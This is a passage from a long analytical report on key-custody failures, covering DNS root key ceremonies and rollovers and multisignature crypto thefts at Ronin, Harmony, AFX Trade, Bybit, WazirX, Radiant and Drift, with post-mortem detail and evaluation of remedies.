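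A temporary key has a different safeguard, which is that resolver operators must choose to trust it. PTI can make the key outside its secure sites without any officer's card, but it then has to publish a new trust anchor for operators to install. An operator who doubts PTI's explanation can refuse, so PTI could not use the key to deceive that operator's resolvers. This safeguard also makes the remedy slow, because resolvers that check signatures will reject a root zone signed with the temporary key until they have its trust anchor.

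Drilling a box therefore protects continuity better, but it also leaves more room for misuse, because nobody outside PTI has to do anything.

If recovery share holders are absent, staff cannot get their shares by drilling open safe deposit boxes, because the shares are not kept on site. If too few share holders respond, PTI has to create a new root key and persuade resolver operators to adopt it.

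### Why replacing the root key takes years

In a planned replacement, or rollover, PTI adds the new public key to the root zone's list of keys and signs that list with the old key. A resolver that follows RFC 5011, the standard for automatic updates, adds the new key to its trust anchors after seeing and verifying it for 30 days. The new key can then take over the signing. PTI later marks the old key as revoked and removes it.

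An emergency may rule out this handover. If PTI has lost the old key, it cannot use it to sign the new one. If a thief has copied the old key, its signature no longer proves that the new key is genuine, because the thief could also sign a false one. In either case, operators would have to install the new trust anchor by hand or through a software update.

The first rollover showed how hard it is to know whether resolvers are ready. In the months before its planned date of October 2017, ICANN and Verisign began collecting signals that some resolvers send to report their trust anchors. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) recalls that the data came from a small group and contained errors. Some resolvers reported keys that the root had never used, and others reported the new key at one time and only the old key at another. Several machines behind one address could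 explain the contradictions.

ICANN postponed the change by a year to investigate. In the meantime, it contacted software developers who had not added the new key and resolver operators who did not seem to be using it. The rollover went ahead on 11 October 2018 with a few disruptions, which Wessels and Arends attribute to poor preparation and configuration.

ICANN then intended to replace the key every three years. According to *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026), it missed the first date because officers could not travel in 2020 to prepare for a change in 2021, and the pandemic continued into the following year. The April 2020 ceremony had produced the urgent signatures, but creating a new key was less urgent and had to wait for normal ceremonies, which resumed in 2022.

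A hardware problem caused the next delay. PTI generated a new root key in April 2023 and copied it to the second site in July. The quorum worked at both sites, but the vendor's support for the HSMs was ending, and the key would have stayed in use after it ended. ICANN abandoned the key, bought HSMs from a different vendor and generated another key, KSK-2024.

KSK-2024 has taken the following route, with dates from IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* and from Arends.

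| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| PTI generates the new key | 26 April 2024 |
| PTI copies it to the other site | 17 July 2024 |
| The new key appears in the root zone | 11 January 2025 |
| Resolvers with automatic updates start to trust it | 10 February 2025 |
| The new key takes over the signing | 11 October 2026 |
| PTI revokes the old key | 11 January 2027 (planned) |
| The old key leaves the root zone | 22 March 2027 (planned) |
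| PTI deletes the old key from its equipment | 29 April 2027 (planned) |

Almost two and a half years passed between the creation of the key and its first use. The old key, KSK-2017, signed for exactly eight years, although APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) puts a root key's nominal operating life at five.

Most of the waiting time was for resolvers to get the new key. According to Wessels and Arends, more than 95 percent of resolvers that send signals had it about 500 days after publication. About 3.5 percent still had the original 2010 key in July 2026, seven years after its revocation. These figures cover only resolvers that send signals, so they do not measure the share of internet users who depend on a resolver without the new key.

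The root key change on 11 October 2026 caused few known problems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a German news report, says that Google's and Cloudflare's public resolvers checked the signatures successfully. Google's resolver was still using a stored copy signed with the old key. Resolvers could keep such copies for up to two days, so some failures could appear late.

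Domain Brief also found isolated complaints in user forums. One administrator reported that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains and that email was stuck. The owner of an ASUS router said that its firmware contained only the old key, so lookups failed when he turned on signature checking. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, ICANN announced on 15 October that it had completed the change as planned and was assessing reports of some affected systems. Neither account gives the number of people affected.

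These small disruptions occurred despite 21 months of public notice and an introduction of the new key signed by an already trusted key. In an emergency, resolver operators might get only the 30 days' notice that ICANN promises in its practice statement, and the new key might not be introduced this way. The smooth change in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that an emergency replacement would go well.

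### Has anyone been permanently locked out?

The root key's custodians have never been permanently locked out of it. IANA's ceremony archive lists a completed signing ceremony for every quarter from the start of 2013 to the end of 2026. For the earlier years, Davies said in February 2020 that PTI had never before needed to reschedule a ceremony. The longest recorded delay caused by a safe fault was three days. The pandemic changed who attended and how often, but Verisign always had signatures to publish.

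The archive has less information about individual officers. Its agendas from May 2013 to November 2025 list 14 replacements of Crypto Officers, three of share holders and two of community representatives in unspecified roles. PTI also reissued the officers' cards in 2022 and 2023. None of these entries mentions a lost key to a deposit box or a box that had to be drilled.

An officer may have lost a key, or PTI may have drilled a box, without it appearing in these records. The agendas describe planned work, and the entry for ceremony 40 lists only PTI's signing of the keys for the second quarter of 2020, omitting the safe that a locksmith had spent 20 hours drilling open. If PTI had forced a single officer's box, the details would more likely be in the annotated script or camera footage of the ceremony where it happened.

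## How did one company come to control five of the nine Ronin keys?

The recorded problems at root key ceremonies have been delays, whereas the Ronin bridge failed by allowing a theft. *Hackers just stole more than a half billion dollars* (Locke, 2022) reports that in March 2022 a thief obtained five of the bridge's nine signatures and withdrew cryptocurrency worth about $622 million. The thief had broken into the systems of Sky Mavis, a company that held only four of the nine keys. The fifth signature came through a permission that another keyholder had given Sky Mavis four months earlier.

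### What the bridge did and who held its keys

Sky Mavis makes Axie Infinity, an online game in which players earn tokens that they can exchange for other currencies. The Ethereum blockchain was poorly suited to the game because, as the blogger Molly White explains, a transaction there could take minutes to days and cost up to many tens of dollars. Sky Mavis therefore built a separate blockchain, Ronin, on which known and trusted parties ran the validators, the computers that check and approve transactions.

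The bridge let players move money between the two blockchains:

1. A player sent ether, Ethereum's currency, to the bridge's contract on Ethereum, which locked it.
2. Once five of the nine validators had signed to confirm the deposit, the player received the same amount of wrapped ether, a token on Ronin that stood for a claim on the locked ether.
3. To withdraw, the player gave up wrapped ether on Ronin, and validators signed a statement that this had happened.
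4. The contract on Ethereum checked the signatures and released the ether if at least five were valid.

Signatures were the contract's only evidence of what had happened on Ronin, so anyone with five of them could withdraw money without giving up any tokens.

Sky Mavis ran four validators. A fifth belonged to Axie DAO, a decentralized autonomous organization (a group that decides by member vote) associated with the game. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the first public account of the theft, does not name the operators of the other four.

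Sky Mavis chose a threshold of five because some validators fell behind the blockchain or got stuck while catching up. With that threshold, the bridge could keep working even if all four of the company's own validators failed, and the company could not pay out money with its four keys alone.

### From a temporary favour to a fifth signature

In November 2021 the game had so many users that Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO to help it distribute free transactions, which spared players the usual network fee. Axie DAO put Sky Mavis on an allowlist, which gave the company standing permission to sign various transactions on the DAO's behalf. The two ended the arrangement in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

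Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), a post-mortem that the company published in April, describes how the thief used it:

1. Attackers were constantly sending Sky Mavis employees spear-phishing messages, which are fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient. One employee fell victim.
2. The thief used that employee's access to get into the company's systems and reached its four validators.
3. The thief then found a way in through the company's gas-free RPC node, a server that passed on transactions without charging a fee, and used it to obtain a signature from Axie DAO's validator.
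4. On 23 March the thief submitted two false withdrawals with five valid signatures. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token meant to be worth one US dollar.

Strictly speaking, Sky Mavis controlled four keys and could obtain a signature from a fifth. *Community Alert* is inconsistent about whether the thief also copied Axie DAO's key. It says that the thief hacked five private keys, but it attributes the fifth signature to the server. The bridge only counted signatures, so either method would have worked, but the difference matters for prevention. An HSM would have stopped anyone from copying Axie DAO's key, but it would still have signed any request that reached it by a permitted route.

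The same document also gives two accounts of the permission. In one, Axie DAO had allowlisted Sky Mavis. In the other, the internet address of Axie DAO's validator had stayed on an allowlist. In both, the permission remained in place after it was no longer needed.

In ITPro's *Cyber attackers' NFT blockchain heist nets hundreds of millions in stolen cryptocurrency*, Ronghui Gu, chief executive of the security firm CertiK, recommended revoking such access once the event it served is over. If Sky Mavis and Axie DAO had done so in December, the thief would have had only four signatures and would have had to compromise a second organization. But the effective threshold had already fallen to one company in November, when the permission was new and in proper use, because a single intrusion at Sky Mavis could then produce a quorum.

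The permission was also too broad. Axie DAO gave it to help with free transactions for players, but it could also be used to sign withdrawals from the bridge. If it had covered only the free transactions, the thief could not have used it to get the fifth signature, even if nobody had revoked it.

### Six days without an alarm

Sky Mavis discovered the theft on 29 March, after a user reported being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether. The thief's withdrawals had been visible on Ethereum's public ledger for six days, but the company had no proper system for tracking large outflows. Meanwhile, people on Ronin kept using wrapped ether that had lost its backing.

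The company then shut the bridge, so a safety failure led to a liveness failure. It first expected to reopen the bridge by the end of April, then in mid or late May, then in mid-June, and reopened it on 28 June, after 91 days. From 2 April, players with access to Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, could withdraw ether through it. Blockworks' *Following Hack, Sky Mavis Reopening Ronin Bridge With Enhanced Security* reports that players without access to Binance could not withdraw their tokens. Fortune (2022) reported that some players, known as scholars, could not repay in-game debts while the bridge was closed.

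Sky Mavis repaid users with its own money and $150 million it raised from investors. According to Ronin's reopening announcement (2022), 56,000 of the stolen ether had belonged to Axie DAO's treasury, and Sky Mavis left that part unpaid while it worked with law enforcement to recover it. Axie DAO, whose validator had supplied the fifth signature, therefore bore almost a third of the loss in ether.

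The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a hacking group linked to North Korea. On 30 March, Sky Mavis said that all the evidence pointed to social engineering (deceiving people) rather than a technical flaw. A day later it named the small number of validators as the root cause. It also admitted, in a statement quoted by Blockworks, that "while racing for mainstream adoption, we made some trade-offs" that left it vulnerable.

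The last explanation fits the evidence best. Sky Mavis set a low threshold to cope with unreliable validators and borrowed another validator's signature to handle heavy traffic. Both choices made the bridge easier to run. The number of validators explains less. A bridge with 90 validators and a threshold of 50 would have been just as exposed if Sky Mavis had run 40 of them and could obtain signatures from ten more.

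### Would the repairs have stopped the theft?

Sky Mavis raised the threshold from five to eight of nine as soon as it discovered the theft. The table compares that change with revoking the permission. It assumes that four separate organizations ran the four validators outside Sky Mavis and Axie DAO. This may overstate their independence, since Blockworks describes all nine validators as in-house.

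| Threshold | Axie DAO's permission | Signatures from an intrusion at Sky Mavis | Separate parties a thief must compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | in place | 5 | 1 |
| 5 of 9 | revoked | 4 | 2 |
| 8 of 9 | in place | 5 | 4 |
| 8 of 9 | revoked | 4 | 5 |

The higher threshold would have stopped the March theft and adds more protection than revoking the permission, but it only makes a signature obtained through that permission less useful. Neither of Sky Mavis's two accounts of the theft lists revoking the permission among the repairs. The company replaced all its validators by 31 March and planned to move its nodes to separate infrastructure, which may also have ended the permission.

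An 8-of-9 scheme makes the bridge less available, because it stops when two validators are missing. If each validator is out of action 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, the bridge would be short of signatures about 7 percent of the time, compared with about 0.003 percent under the old threshold of five. A fault in Sky Mavis's systems could also remove four validators at once, which would stop the bridge under the new threshold but not the old one. The company had originally chosen five to avoid this kind of stoppage. It could tolerate eight in the spring of 2022 because the bridge was closed anyway.

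By late April the company had increased the number of validators from nine to 11. It aimed for 21 within three months and more than 100 in the long run. Adding validators helps only if new parties run them and the threshold rises with the total. The threshold did rise with the total at the reopened bridge, because the bridge set its thresholds as percentages.

**Limits by size.** The reopened bridge also replaced the single threshold with three, according to the value of the withdrawal.

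| Withdrawal | Validator signatures | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| below $1 million | 70% | none |
| $1 million to $10 million | 90% | none |
| $10 million or more | 90% | human review, over seven days |

This handles unreliable validators better than requiring eight of the nine to approve every withdrawal. Ordinary players can withdraw money while several validators are down, and only large payments have to wait for nearly all of them. The two withdrawals of March 2022 totaled about $622 million, so at least one would have gone to a human reviewer, who could have compared it with the records on Ronin.

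A thief with enough signatures could still have divided the money into withdrawals of just under $10 million. To counter this, the company limited withdrawals without review to $50 million a day. Even with that limit, a thief who went unnoticed for six days could have taken $300 million, about half of the actual loss. The protection therefore depends on how closely someone watches the bridge. The company also allowed an administrator to reset the limit if users reached it early in the day. This makes the bridge more convenient, but an intruder with the administrator's access could remove the limit.

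Sky Mavis promised more security training, work-only devices and a "zero-trust" organization, which checks every connection, even those inside its own network. These measures make it harder for a thief to get from one employee to four validators, but a thief who succeeded would still get just as many signatures.

Finally, the company gave a second group of keyholders, called governors, the power to vote to add or remove validators, change thresholds and upgrade the bridge's contracts. Ronin compared the governors' keys to a cold wallet, which is kept offline and rarely used, and the validators' keys to a hot wallet, which is in constant use. The bridge now depended on two quorums, because the governors could override the rule that validators had to follow.

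### The upgrade that set the required vote to zero

On 6 August 2024, an upgrade made through the governors' process left the bridge paying out without any valid approval. The parties who approved withdrawals were called operators. By then there were 22, and at least 70 percent of them, or 16, had to approve each withdrawal, according to *Introduction to Ronin Network Bridge*, a technical analysis by the security firm Three Sigma.

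The contract calculated the requirement as a percentage of the operators' total voting weight instead of storing the number 16. The upgrade changed where the contract looked up that total. The new code's first set-up function, initializeV3, should have recorded the total in its new place, but the upgrade ran only the second, initializeV4. The total therefore kept its default value of zero. Any percentage of zero is zero, so a withdrawal with no valid approvals met the requirement.

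Beosin's *Ronin Bridge Security Analysis Audit* (2024), which Ronin hosts on its site, confirms this. Its testers simulated reopening the bridge as the upgrade had left it and made withdrawals with fake credentials. When they set the missing weights and tried again, the withdrawal failed. They found no other parameters that the upgrade had left unset.

| Time on 6 August 2024 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
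| 8:48 a.m. | the upgrade takes effect |
| 9:37 a.m. | a bot withdraws about 4,000 ether, worth $9.8 million |
| 10:11 a.m. | a second withdrawal takes about 2 million USDC |
| 10:15 a.m. | Ronin pauses the bridge |

The withdrawals went to MEV bots, programs that look for profitable opportunities in pending transactions and try to act on them first. Their operators behaved as white hats, people who exploit a flaw to report it. They returned everything the same day and received a $500,000 reward (The Block, *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats*, 2024). The bridge held more than $850 million at the time.

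The effective threshold was zero, so a thief didn't need to steal a key or deceive an operator. The 2022 repairs had made a quorum of operators much harder to obtain, but they didn't help once the contract stopped requiring one. The limit on withdrawal size did help, because the contract applied it separately from the count of approvals. Both withdrawals were the largest the bridge allowed in a single transaction. Someone could have repeated them, so the limit only slowed withdrawals until Ronin paused the bridge. Ronin reacted within about 40 minutes, compared with six days in 2022, but outsiders alerted it both times.

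The governors could have rejected the upgrade, but to spot the fault they would have had to notice something missing. According to Beosin, the proposal set token limits, ran initializeV4, and changed some addresses and administrative rights. Each step was legitimate, so a governor who checked every line could have approved the proposal in good faith. A test withdrawal with false signatures on a simulated copy would have exposed the problem at once. Three Sigma, which sells audits, says the team deployed the contract without an audit.

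Ronin commissioned further checks before reopening its bridge. In October 2024 its validators voted to adopt a cross-chain service from the company Chainlink, and Ronin retired its own bridge in April 2025.

### Harmony Horizon and AFX Trade

The theft of about $100 million from the Horizon bridge in June 2022 shows a different route to a quorum. Horizon, which connected the Harmony blockchain to others, required signatures from only two of its five validators, according to Halborn, a security firm. Harmony's chief executive, Stephen Tse, said his team had found evidence of compromised private keys, ForkLog reports.

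In addition to the signing threshold, Harmony split each key into two parts, both needed to use it. Ducklin (2022) reports in *Harmony blockchain loses nearly $100M due to hacked private keys* that the thief obtained both parts of at least two keys. Splitting the keys would have made a real difference only if no single intruder could have reached both parts.

Harmony's rule openly required only two of five keys, whereas Ronin's rule looked sound and failed because of a permission it did not mention. Like Sky Mavis, Harmony gave up most of its spare keys after a theft. It raised the number of required signers to four, according to Rekt's *Harmony Bridge*, so losing two keys would cause a lockout, compared with four under the old rule.

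AFX Trade, a cryptocurrency exchange, had a stricter rule than Ronin's and still lost $24.15 million on 22 July 2026. Its bridge divided 10,000 voting units among seven validators and required 6,667 to approve a payment. The thief used five validators' keys, which carried 7,142 units (Halborn, 2026). That is almost five sevenths of the total, so the scheme worked much like an ordinary 5-of-7.

Rekt's *AFX Trade* (2026), an account by anonymous authors, adds that the same validators had been in place since the bridge opened in May. It cites a security firm's inference that the thief had compromised the system outside the blockchain that produced the signatures. If one system produced all five signatures, the effective threshold was one, as at Ronin. The thief may instead have broken into five separate organizations, which would mean that the scheme was as strong as it looked and the attacker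 was unusually capable. The public evidence does not settle which happened. Investigators have tentatively linked the theft to a North Korean group.

AFX had announced an outside audit of the bridge 49 days before the theft. The audit covered the contract, which worked as intended. An auditor who reads only the code can confirm that it requires 6,667 units but cannot tell whether one intruder could collect them. Xakep (2026), a Russian computer security magazine, reports that stolen keys and administrator access overtook contract flaws as the main cause of losses in decentralized finance, the part of the cryptocurrency business that runs on such contracts, in the first eight months of 2026.

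The AFX bridge also had a delay, as Ronin's did for large withdrawals, but it allowed only 200 seconds to dispute a request. Nobody stopped the payment in that time, and AFX made its first public statement three hours after a monitoring firm raised the alarm. Ronin's seven-day delay would have given people time to investigate. In 200 seconds, only an automatic check could have stopped the payment, and it would have needed evidence other than the validators' signatures, which were valid.

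## How did human signers come to approve thefts from their own wallets?

The Ronin thief got signatures from servers without deceiving the people responsible for the keys about any particular payment. In four later thefts, honest keyholders kept their keys but signed the requests that made the thefts possible, because they were mistaken about what those requests did. The victims were the cryptocurrency exchanges WazirX and Bybit, the lending service Radiant Capital and the trading service Drift Protocol. Together they lost about $2 billion.

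| Theft | Signatures required | What the signers believed they were approving | What the request handed over | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WazirX, July 2024 | 4 of 6 | ordinary token transfers | control of the wallet, as WazirX suspects | $235 million |
| Radiant, October 2024 | 3 of 11 | a routine change to token rewards | control of its contracts | $50–58 million |
| Bybit, February 2025 | 3 of 6 | a transfer between its own wallets | control of the wallet | $1.46 billion |
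| Drift, April 2026 | 2 of 5 | unclear | administrator's powers | $285 million |

### What Bybit's executives saw and what they signed

Bybit, based in Dubai, kept ether worth well over $1 billion in a cold wallet. Moving it took signatures from three of six keyholders, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). Staff operated the wallet through the website of Safe, a company that offers free multisignature software. CriptoNoticias, a Spanish-language news site, reports that they moved some ether to a more frequently used wallet every two or three weeks.

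On 21 February 2025 Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives had to approve one of these transfers. Zhou signed last. In a livestream two hours after the theft, recounted in CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said he had checked that the web address belonged to Safe, and that the page had shown the correct recipient and details. He then signed with a hardware wallet, a small device that stores a private key and signs without releasing it. Half an hour later his chief financial officer phoned and told him, "All of the ethereum is gone," according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), reprinted from the New York Times.

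Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed the deception for the security firm NCC Group. In outline, it went as follows:

1. The attackers got into a Safe developer's computer and used it to alter a file that Safe's website sent to visitors' browsers.
2. The altered code left other customers alone and waited for someone to start a transfer from Bybit's wallet.
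3. Each signer's screen showed the intended transfer, while the code sent a different request to the hardware wallet.
4. After each signature the code put the original details back, so the next signer also saw an ordinary transfer.
5. Once they had three signatures, the attackers submitted the request to the ledger themselves.

The request replaced the program that governed the wallet with one the attackers had written, which let them withdraw money without further signatures from Bybit. Zhou had expected to move about 13,000 ether. The attackers took more than 401,000, along with other tokens, within 13 blocks of the ledger, or about two and a half minutes.

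Zhou's hardware wallet, which was separate from Safe's website, showed him the altered request, but as a block of code instead of a recipient and an amount. Zhou said he had not checked the code in full. This was blind signing, because he had no practical way to work out for himself what the request would do. The law firm Mishcon de Reya contrasts it with "clear signing", in which a signer can fully verify the details before approving.

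A more careful signer might still have approved the altered request. Rivas and colleagues compared the genuine and altered requests in common signing software and found them easy to confuse, because neither was in plain language. The altered request did contain one suspicious setting, which allowed outside code to rewrite the wallet and which Bybit's ether transfers did not normally use. But Bybit had used the same setting for a legitimate transfer of another token on 14 January, so a signer who noticed it could have thought it normal.

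### Where the investigators found the fault

Investigators first suspected the signers' computers, because North Korean hackers often got into exchanges by deceiving staff. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits wrote in *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) that the attackers appeared to have compromised several signers' devices. samczsun recalls in *Demystifying the North Korean Threat* that nobody had considered or prepared for an attack on the wallet provider.

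Five days later Bybit released interim findings from the forensic firm Sygnia, summarized in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). Sygnia traced the attack to Safe's cloud storage and found no intrusion at Bybit. It found the altered code on every computer that had started or signed the transaction. The attackers had put clean files back on Safe's server two minutes after the theft. Bybit (2025) announced that a second firm, Verichains, also found no sign of a break-in at Bybit. Safe confirmed that the attackers had used a developer's machine. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea and calls this activity TraderTraitor.

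Three executives signed with three keys, but all of them relied on the same file from the same company, so the wallet's effective threshold was one.

People in the industry disagreed about who was to blame. Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the exchange Binance, criticized Safe's explanation as vague but also asked whether the signers had failed to verify the request properly. Charles Guillemet, an executive at Ledger, called such a lapse "completely unacceptable" in 2025, according to heise online's *Biggest theft in history*. Ledger made the hardware wallet that Zhou used and sells companies a rival to Safe's product, so Guillemet was not neutral. Zhou conceded that Bybit should have moved to a better system. The forensic findings make Safe responsible for the false page, but Bybit chose to protect more than $1 billion with devices whose display its signers couldn't read.

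### Failed requests at WazirX and Radiant

WazirX, an Indian exchange, lost about $234.9 million from a wallet in July 2024. Its staff held five of the wallet's six keys, and Liminal, the company that provided the interface, held the sixth. The thieves used three WazirX signatures and one from Liminal, according to Inc42's *WazirX’s Crypto Heist*.

The attackers had collected the WazirX signatures from transactions that failed. Employees tried to make ordinary transfers but signed data for a different request. Liminal's server blocked one attempt because the signed data did not match the request it had prepared. It passed another on, but the ledger rejected it because one employee's signature did not match the transaction. *A deep dive of the $230 Million WazirX Compromise* traced all three WazirX signatures in the final theft to failed transactions.

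The failures were a warning that nobody acted on. Liminal says in its report that the employee would have seen an error message. An employee could easily mistake such a message for a technical fault, and trying again would have given the attackers another chance. Blocking the transaction also didn't destroy the signature, which could still be used elsewhere.

Liminal's signature added little protection. Its system supplied the fourth and last signature automatically once it had enough valid ones from the client, according to CryptoSlate's *Liminal says infrastructure was not responsible for WazirX hack, blames compromised devices*. At most three people had therefore looked at what the signatures were for.

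WazirX and Liminal blame each other, and each had an obvious interest in its own version. PYMNTS reports that WazirX said Liminal's interface had shown WazirX employees something different from what they signed. WazirX later said it had found no evidence that their machines were compromised (CryptoSlate's *WazirX finds no evidence of compromised devices, blames Liminal security*). Liminal denied a breach and said the attackers had compromised three WazirX devices. If WazirX is right, one fault at Liminal misled all three employees, much as at Bybit, whereas Liminal's version requires the attackers to have got into three machines.

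Before the theft from Radiant Capital on 16 October 2024, an attacker posed as a former contractor and sent a file containing malware, according to CertiK. The malware infected the computers of three core developers. CryptoPotato's *Radiant Capital Releases Post-Mortem Analysis of $50M Attack* reports that they believed they were approving a routine adjustment to emissions, the rate at which the service pays out reward tokens. Their screens showed this adjustment, but their hardware wallets received a different transaction. QuillAudits' *Yet Again?* (2025) notes that any three of the 11 signers could approve an upgrade of the contracts, so the attacker had enough signatures.

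Radiant's developers had been more careful than most, reviewing the transactions and running them through a simulator before signing. But the simulator tested only the request they gave it, which was the harmless one shown on their screens. Some transactions failed, which raised no alarm. Halborn's *Explained* article on the Radiant theft says that occasional failures were normal, so the attacker could gather signatures without visibly disturbing the process.

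Afterwards Radiant cut the number of signers to seven and required four of them to approve a transaction, CryptoSlate reports. Suppose an attacker targets every signer and has a one in ten chance of deceiving each, independently of the others. The chance of deceiving at least three out of 11, as needed under the old rule, is about 9 percent, while the chance of deceiving at least four out of seven is about 0.3 percent. However, losing four keys now causes a lockout, compared with nine before. Because the calculation treats each deception as independent, it doesn't apply to a case like Bybit's, in which one altered page deceived everyone who opened it.

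Bybit could have learned from both thefts, since in each the signers' screens didn't match what they signed. Trail of Bits had also published general advice in 2018 on the risk of compromised hardware wallets and the need for well-secured computers. According to Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident When Research Meets Reality*, the firm reported in July 2024 that attackers were manipulating legitimate transactions through Safe's protocol. None of this predicted an attack through Safe's own website, but a company that had planned for one signer seeing a false screen would have been better prepared for all of them seeing one.

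### Drift's approvals signed in advance

Drift Protocol, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026. The attackers spent months preparing. According to Xakep, they posed as a quantitative trading fund, went to conferences and met Drift's developers in person.

The attackers targeted Drift's security council, a group of five whose approval could transfer the administrator's powers. An ordinary Solana transaction expires within a minute or two if nobody submits it. A feature called a durable nonce removes this limit, so people who work offline or in different time zones can sign a transaction now and submit it much later. Halborn's *Explained* article on Drift says that the attackers tricked council members into signing transactions with hidden approvals for privileged functions. Fortune's *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with 280 million from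 Solana* (2026) reports that the approvals were used weeks after they were signed.

It is less certain how the attackers misled signers at Drift than at Bybit. BlockSec, a security firm, studied the public ledger before Drift had published a full account, and could conclude only that two of the five members had signed after phishing or misleading requests.

QuiverCrypto's *Drift Protocol Exploit*, a less established source than the security firms, reports that on 26 March Drift moved its council to a rule that let any two of five members approve a transaction, with no time lock (a compulsory wait before execution). Six days later, the attackers submitted two of the signed transactions one second apart and became Drift's administrator.

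The attackers had already created a token and traded it among themselves until it appeared to be worth a dollar, with only a few thousand dollars behind it. As administrator, they made Drift accept the token as collateral, loosened the withdrawal limits and borrowed real assets against the token. Xakep reports that the withdrawals took 128 seconds, while QuillAudits' *Drift Protocol $285M Multisig Exploit (Explained)* (2026) gives just under 12 minutes. Fortune reports that the blockchain analysis firm Elliptic found the pattern consistent with earlier North Korean thefts.

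According to Xakep, which does not name the auditor, a 2024 audit had already identified the weak mechanism but rated the risk as minor because only the administrator could call the function. That reasoning was sound only as long as Drift was the administrator. The rating also needed to account for how hard it would be for someone else to become the administrator, which by the end of March 2026 required misleading two people.

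### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone used a particular key to approve particular data, but not that the signer understood the data. Zhou's signature was genuine, and it would have looked the same on any ledger if he had read and understood every line.

The signer may also no longer want what the signature approves. Drift's council members had no chance to reconsider when the attackers submitted the members' approvals. WazirX employees who saw a transaction fail had reason to think the matter was over, but their signatures remained usable. The ledger accepts a failed or forgotten request for as long as its rules allow, even though people usually assume the request is no longer valid.

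A set of signatures also doesn't show that the signers checked separately. If three signers each have an even chance of noticing a false request and check independently, all three miss it one time in eight. If they rely on each other and look so briefly that each signer's chance of noticing falls to one in five, all three miss it about 51 percent of the time, slightly more often than one careful signer would. If all three look only at the same false page, adding signers makes no difference. CriptoNoticias suggests that Zhou, who signed after the others, may have trusted the multisignature process to be safe.

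### Would a readable screen or a second channel have helped?

Nobody has tested the remedies in a controlled trial, so the main evidence about them comes from which safeguards the victims had and lacked.

Bybit had an independent display, but it failed because it was unreadable. Some hardware wallets show requests in a more structured form, and Rivas and colleagues think these can protect a signer even when the laptop is fully compromised. But they found that the current standard for such messages cannot show the details of an instruction nested inside another, which is where the attackers hid theirs. They suggest a simpler wallet that can only make transfers, so that every request fits on a small screen as an amount and a recipient.

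Such a wallet would help even if nobody read the screen. At Bybit, it would have rejected the request to replace its program, no matter how many people had signed. WazirX had a related safeguard, a list of approved recipients, but it suspects that the signed request transferred control of the wallet. Such a list can't protect a wallet if the same signers can be tricked into replacing the wallet's rules. But owners sometimes need to change those rules, for example to replace a signer, so they need a separate procedure for that. Attackers would then target that procedure, and they could succeed if it were as easy to satisfy as Drift's council.

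After the Radiant theft, Safe recommended using signing devices from different vendors, according to ChainCatcher's *Safe responds to the blind signature security incident and recommends multi-device signing*. This protects against a fault in one vendor's product. At Bybit, devices from different vendors would all still have received the false request from Safe's page, though one might have displayed it more clearly.

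Checking requests through a second channel has better support. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers calculate the hash of the intended request on a separate, secure computer and compare it with the hash shown on the hardware wallet. At Bybit, the two hashes would have differed. The same comparison would probably have exposed the swapped requests at WazirX and Radiant.

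Signers need to check a request against a value that comes from outside the system that might be compromised. In root key ceremonies, Verisign's representative reads out a hash that Verisign calculated itself. Signers can't get the same protection by phoning one another. At Bybit, three signers comparing their screens would all have seen an ordinary transfer, and even the hashes on their hardware wallets would have matched, because all three devices had received the same false request.

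A second channel also can't reveal a lie about a request's purpose. If Drift's council members signed exactly the data on their screens but misunderstood what it would do, the hashes would have matched. They would have needed someone other than the requester to explain its effects.

Trail of Bits also recommended dedicated signing computers. These would have made the attack on Radiant harder, since the malware was on the developers' own machines. But at Bybit, even an uninfected computer would have loaded the altered page from Safe. The firm published this advice the day before Sygnia's findings came out and said that some of its own assumptions about Bybit might be wrong.

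Automatic checks did not stop the thefts at Bybit and WazirX. Bybit's AI system for detecting suspicious withdrawals probably did not cover Safe's website, where the deception took place, according to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM. Rivas and colleagues infer that Safe's server accepted signatures that did not match the request stored with them, and they confirmed that it now rejects such mismatches. They also suggest an internal service that compares each transaction with a company's policies. Attackers could bypass this service unless the wallet required its approval, since those at Bybit submitted the signed request directly to the ledger. At WazirX, Liminal was in a position to block the theft because it held a key. Its server caught a mismatch, but Liminal then signed automatically when the next set of signatures was valid.

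### Would expiry or delay have stopped the thefts?

The Drift theft is the best evidence for making approvals expire. If the approvals had lapsed after a day, the attackers could not have collected them weeks ahead and waited for a convenient moment. They would have had to finish preparing the false token first and then deceive two members just before the theft, which would have been harder but not impossible. Ordinary Solana transactions already expire, but using a durable nonce prevents this.

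Putting a time limit on signatures would not have helped at Bybit, because the attackers used them almost at once. At WazirX, it could have helped only if the limit was shorter than the time between the failed transactions and the theft. Cancelling the signatures as soon as a transaction failed would have been more reliable. In wallets of this type, owners can cancel signatures by completing a harmless transaction with the same serial number, which invalidates any earlier signature for that number.

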